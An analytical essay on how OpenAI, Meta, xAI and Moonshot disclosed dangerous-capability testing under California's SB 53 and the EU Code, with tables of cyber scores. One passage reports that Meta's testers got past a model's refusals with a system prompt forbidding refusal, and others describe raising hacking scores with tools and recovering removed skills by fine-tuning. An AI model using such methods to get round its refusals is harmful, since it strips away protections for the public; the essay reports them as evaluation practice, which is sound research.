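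OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, a year after lobbying against it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wants the law to require stronger security and monitoring for serious incidents while developers train and test their models. One technology executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the safeguards might also be necessary. The proposals, as reported, would make testing safer but would not require developers to disclose more about their elicitation.

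## Companies bound by different rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the same codes and faced the same laws, so comparing them cannot separate one rule's effect from another's. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had different combinations of obligations.

| Company | Seoul commitments | EU Code, safety chapter | SB 53, large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Yes |
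| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| xAI | Signed | Signed | Under the law, but size tier unconfirmed |
| Meta | Signed | Declined | Probably |
| Moonshot | Not on the published lists | Not a known signatory | Unclear |

The last column is the least certain. METR names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as companies that SB 53 governs, and Anthropic has published a framework for complying with it. METR does not name Meta, whose revenue is far above the law's revenue threshold, but it is unclear whether any Meta model reaches the computing threshold of 10^26 operations.

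Llama 4, Meta's main release of 2025, fell well short of that threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token of data. The larger training run, for the Scout model, used 17 billion active parameters and about 40 trillion tokens, or roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the threshold. Meta's next model, Muse Spark, may have used much more. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that its new methods match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the computing power, but that claim doesn't include the total used for Muse Spark.

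Meta declined the EU Code but is still subject to EU law. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives 8 April 2026 as the date the company placed Muse Spark on the EU market. If the model poses systemic risk under the AI Act, Meta must show by means other than the Code that it meets the Act's safety duties. Moonshot, the least bound of the six companies, could face the same duties for models it offers in the EU.

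### Meta's cyber tests and the jump from 5% to 100%

In April 2024, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues published *CyberSecEval 2*, Meta's set of security tests, and ran the tests on models from several companies. In the buffer overflow tests, a model had to find an input that would overrun a program's memory and make the program print an otherwise impossible score. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo earned 5% of the available points. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

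Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran the tests. Meta had given each model the program's source code and asked for a single answer, without letting it write out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let the model reason, browse the code, run Python and watch the program in a debugger, over up to 16 steps.

| Set-up for GPT-4 Turbo | Score |
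|---|---|
| Meta's published result | 5% |
| Meta's prompt, one attempt, run again | 2% |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 20% |
| Tools and up to 16 steps, one attempt | 71% |
| Tools and up to 16 steps, ten attempts | 100% |

Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt reached only 20%, so most of the improvement came from the tools and the room to work. The prompt's wording also mattered. Meta's prompt had not told the model that it needed to exploit a memory fault. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, rose from 26% to 72% with 20 attempts.

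Better elicitation also exposed a flaw that made some scores too high. GPT-4 Turbo scored 76% on a harder set of memory tests, but some of the programs had an unintended easy solution. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the model scored 55%.

Stein-Perlman later cited the jump from 5% to 100% as an example of Meta's poor elicitation. The tests and original set-up were Meta's, but the model was OpenAI's, so the result does not show that Meta had understated what a Llama model could do. Glazunov and Brand also agreed with part of Meta's conclusion, since they thought models needed substantial progress before they could help professional security researchers in their daily work. Meta was probably right about the risk at the time, but the 5% score was poor evidence for its conclusion. Outsiders could discover this because Meta had published its tests and prompt.

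### Llama 4 and Muse Spark

Meta told readers much less about its tests of Llama 4. In February 2025, two months before releasing the model, Meta (2025) published its first safety framework and linked it to the Seoul commitments, which is good evidence that the commitments influenced the framework. On transparency, though, Meta promised only to keep sharing relevant information through model cards, research papers and guidance for developers.

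Meta's model card for Llama 4 Scout, reproduced in NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, has one paragraph on chemical and biological weapons and another on cyberattacks. Meta wrote that it had used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" for the weapons risks and had developed challenges to test automated hacking, but it gave no scores for either. For ordinary mathematics and coding benchmarks, it gave the scores, the metric and the number of worked examples in the prompt. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute said the cyber reporting had minimal details and no quantitative results.

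Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and described its tests in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which is more than 150 pages long.

| Item | Llama 4 (April 2025) | Muse Spark (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Not met: no distinction between Scout and Maverick | Partly met: several versions, usually identified, but mislabelled in a summary table |
| Safeguards active | Not met: no statement for these tests | Met: refusal rates, and how testers got past refusals |
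| Elicitation techniques | Not met: no prompts, tools or attempts | Met for cyber; partly met for biology, with the jailbreak described only in outline |
| Results under other conditions | Not met: no results | Met: scores by attempts, time and tokens, and a check with a second scaffold |
| Remaining under-elicitation | Not met: only a general warning that tests cannot cover everything | Met: some biology results described as a lower bound, with reasons |

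The cyber section is the strongest. Meta's testers gave the model Bash, Python and a standard set of hacking tools, and allowed it 24 hours and roughly a million tokens across repeated summaries of its work. On Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, Muse Spark solved 65.4% with one attempt, 79.0% with ten and 82.2% with thirty. If its attempts had been independent and every challenge equally hard for it, ten attempts would have raised the score above 99.9%. The much smaller gains show that some challenges remained out of reach even after thirty attempts. Meta also disclosed that it allowed up to 100 submitted answers per challenge, and that allowing only one would have lowered the single-attempt score by 5.6 percentage points.

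Meta checked its scaffold by running a competitor's model in it. On CyberGym, a benchmark that uses vulnerabilities in real software, Muse Spark scored 43.5%, while Anthropic had reported 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 scored 72.2% in Meta's simpler scaffold, so the scaffold probably doesn't explain Muse Spark's lower score.

Muse Spark may have been under-elicited despite the check. Meta reviewed the transcripts and found that Muse Spark mostly read the code and guessed at inputs, whereas Opus compiled the program and inspected how it ran. A prompt telling Muse Spark to do the same might have improved its score, and readers can make this objection only because Meta described the failures.

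Meta used a helpful-only version of its model for its most sensitive chemical and biological tests, but even that version often refused. The testers therefore wrote a system prompt with a new safety policy that forbade refusal, and excluded any remaining refusals. They ran the tests on isolated computers without tools. Meta cautioned that a model with internet access or uploaded documents would probably do significantly better.

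Meta states in its summary table that all its capability scores come from the ordinary model, but in its charts it attributes several of the same scores, including those on these sensitive tests, to the helpful-only version. This discrepancy matters less than missing results would, but someone who read only the summary would misjudge which model Meta had tested.

The charts, published a year after Llama 4 Maverick's release, also include biology results for that model. Maverick scored 85.9% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, compared with about 60% for experts on a subset of the questions. On SecureBio's virology test, it scored 26.1% in the recommended format. OpenAI has reported an expert score of 22.1% on that test, although the two companies may not have used identical sets of questions. These results do not show that Maverick was dangerous, but they would have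 been useful in April 2025, when Meta let anyone download the model, because nobody could recall it afterwards.

### Why Meta's reporting changed

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published with Muse Spark, contains several signs of SB 53's influence:

- It adds loss of control, which the law covers and Meta's 2025 framework did not.
- It defines catastrophic cyberattacks by large-scale casualties or financial loss, much as the law defines catastrophic risk.
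- It promises authorities summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, and reasons for redactions in public reports.
- It protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", almost the same wording as in the law's whistleblower rules.

The EU Code could explain why Meta added loss of control, but the Code also covers harmful manipulation, which Google added to its framework and Meta did not. Meta's choice of risks therefore looks closer to California's SB 53 than to the Code. It matches neither exactly, because both include nuclear and radiological weapons, which Meta's framework leaves out.

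None of these similarities concerns elicitation, where Meta went well beyond SB 53. It promised that its reports would include "details about elicitation, time and resources spent". It also promised to give agents a generous token budget, review transcripts for easily fixed failures, and compare results with human experts where possible. Critics and government testers had urged similar practices, and the EU Code calls for signatories to describe most of them to the AI Office. Meta had refused to sign the Code, but it promised to tell the public more about its elicitation than the Code requires signatories to publish.

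SB 53 may make those promises enforceable. Meta, for example, promised to use a "task-optimized agent scaffold", but the Muse Spark report describes Meta's own scaffold as minimal. Meta could reply that Irregular used an optimised scaffold on Irregular's private challenges and the results were not significantly different. A company worried mainly about legal exposure would probably have promised less, so the law is a poor explanation for this part of the framework.

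The case that SB 53 caused the report itself is stronger, though incomplete. Muse Spark came out three months after the law took effect, and the report contains the risk assessments and outside testing that large developers must summarise under the law. But the law requires a report only for models above the computing threshold, and Muse Spark may have been below it. The report is also dated 28 April, 20 days after the release, although Meta's launch-day announcement presented it as published that day, so the later date may be that of a revision.

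Criticism alone does not explain the timing well. If Glazunov and Brand's results had pushed Meta to disclose more, the improvement should have appeared by Llama 4, ten months later, but Meta published no reproducible results then. The criticism fits the content of the later disclosure much better, since Meta's 2026 tests allowed room for reasoning, tools, automatic checking and repeated attempts, as Glazunov and Brand had recommended. By then, however, these methods were standard among leading developers, and Meta could have copied them from a competitor's system card.

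Meta gave a different reason in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), saying that more capable models needed a more advanced approach to safety. It mentioned neither the law nor its critics. This explanation is plausible because Meta judged that Muse Spark probably posed a high chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and so had to explain why releasing the model was acceptable.

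Two changes inside Meta may also have contributed to the fuller disclosure. A new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, built Muse Spark, and the division's safety staff wrote the report. Meta also kept the model's weights private. In 2025 it had argued that open weights let the wider community assess a model independently. Meta could not make that argument for Muse Spark, so a detailed report was the main way to show outsiders what the model could do.

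Meta's fuller reporting extended beyond one launch. The company published the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, on a version that coordinates several agents, and then the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* in July 2026. A lasting change in policy explains this better than a single response to bad publicity, but either a law or a new safety team could have produced that change.

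### xAI

xAI signed the part of the EU Code that Meta refused, so if the Code improved public disclosure, xAI should have gained more from it. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025, the month the final Code came out and shortly before the AI Act's duties began. It had published a model card for Grok 4 by 19 September, the date of xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), which refers back to the earlier card.

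The order of events does not show whether regulation or criticism prompted xAI's card, which appeared by mid-September. Critics had complained by June that developers other than the largest few had apparently run no dangerous-capability tests, and xAI also had the Code and the new duties to consider that summer.

xAI described a test of whether a model would help with serious crimes, including cyberattacks and the creation of biological weapons. This test measures the model's willingness to help, not its ability. Meta lists xAI among the developers that use Cybench before release, so xAI also tested ability.

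The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison found no elicitation techniques in the public reports of either xAI, which had signed the Code's safety chapter, or Meta, which had refused to. This is only weak evidence against the Code's influence, because xAI's Grok 4 predated the duties.

### Moonshot

Moonshot, the least bound by rules of the six companies, still disclosed some information about a dangerous capability. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate, but the score was still far above its predecessor's 33%.

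The comparison is useful because it measures the effect of a safeguard, but it doesn't describe the elicitation. Readers can't learn from the scores alone how many attempts the model had, which tools it used or when the testers stopped.

The most important missing condition is fine-tuning, since an attacker could download Kimi, train it on the kind of material that Moonshot removed and perhaps recover much of the lost skill. A score of 81% without such training is therefore a lower bound on what a capable attacker could achieve. In its framework, Meta promises that before releasing a model's weights it will train the model further in the relevant area to estimate the most the model could do.

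No rule in the table explains why Moonshot published the cut, but outside pressure might. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported weak cyber results for the earlier Kimi K3, along with a warning about the misuse of open models and an American official's accusation that Moonshot had trained on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Such scrutiny gives a company reason to show restraint. Moonshot may also have wanted to advertise a model that was safer and much better at hacking than its predecessor.

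### What the three cases favour

The cases favour California's SB 53 somewhat over the EU Code as a reason for a company to publish a full safety report. Meta refused to sign the Code, yet it made the largest improvement, soon after SB 53 took effect. xAI signed the Code but had published nothing on elicitation by November 2025. The comparison is uneven because xAI's record here ends before SB 53 took effect.

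The cases give less support to the idea that any rule led companies to describe elicitation in detail. SB 53 did not require the most useful parts of Meta's report. Critics had asked for many of those parts, but their requests had no visible effect on Llama 4, so criticism alone was probably not enough. Other factors, such as a more capable model or new staff willing to act on the criticism, probably contributed. Moonshot's disclosure suggests that a company may volunteer a striking safety result without a rule, though it is easier to volunteer a result than a full account of the method behind it.

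Selection weakens all of this evidence, because companies that already disclose a lot give up little by signing a code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed more about elicitation than their rivals before the Code existed. SB 53 is mandatory, but it mostly covers companies with the strongest models, and those companies have more to explain.

Refusing to sign the Code can also change what a company publishes. If the AI Act's safety duties apply to Muse Spark, Meta, which declined the Code, has to convince the European Commission in some other way that it meets them, and a detailed public report would help. In that case EU law would have contributed to Meta's fuller disclosure, and counting Meta as outside the EU's influence would understate the effect of European regulation.
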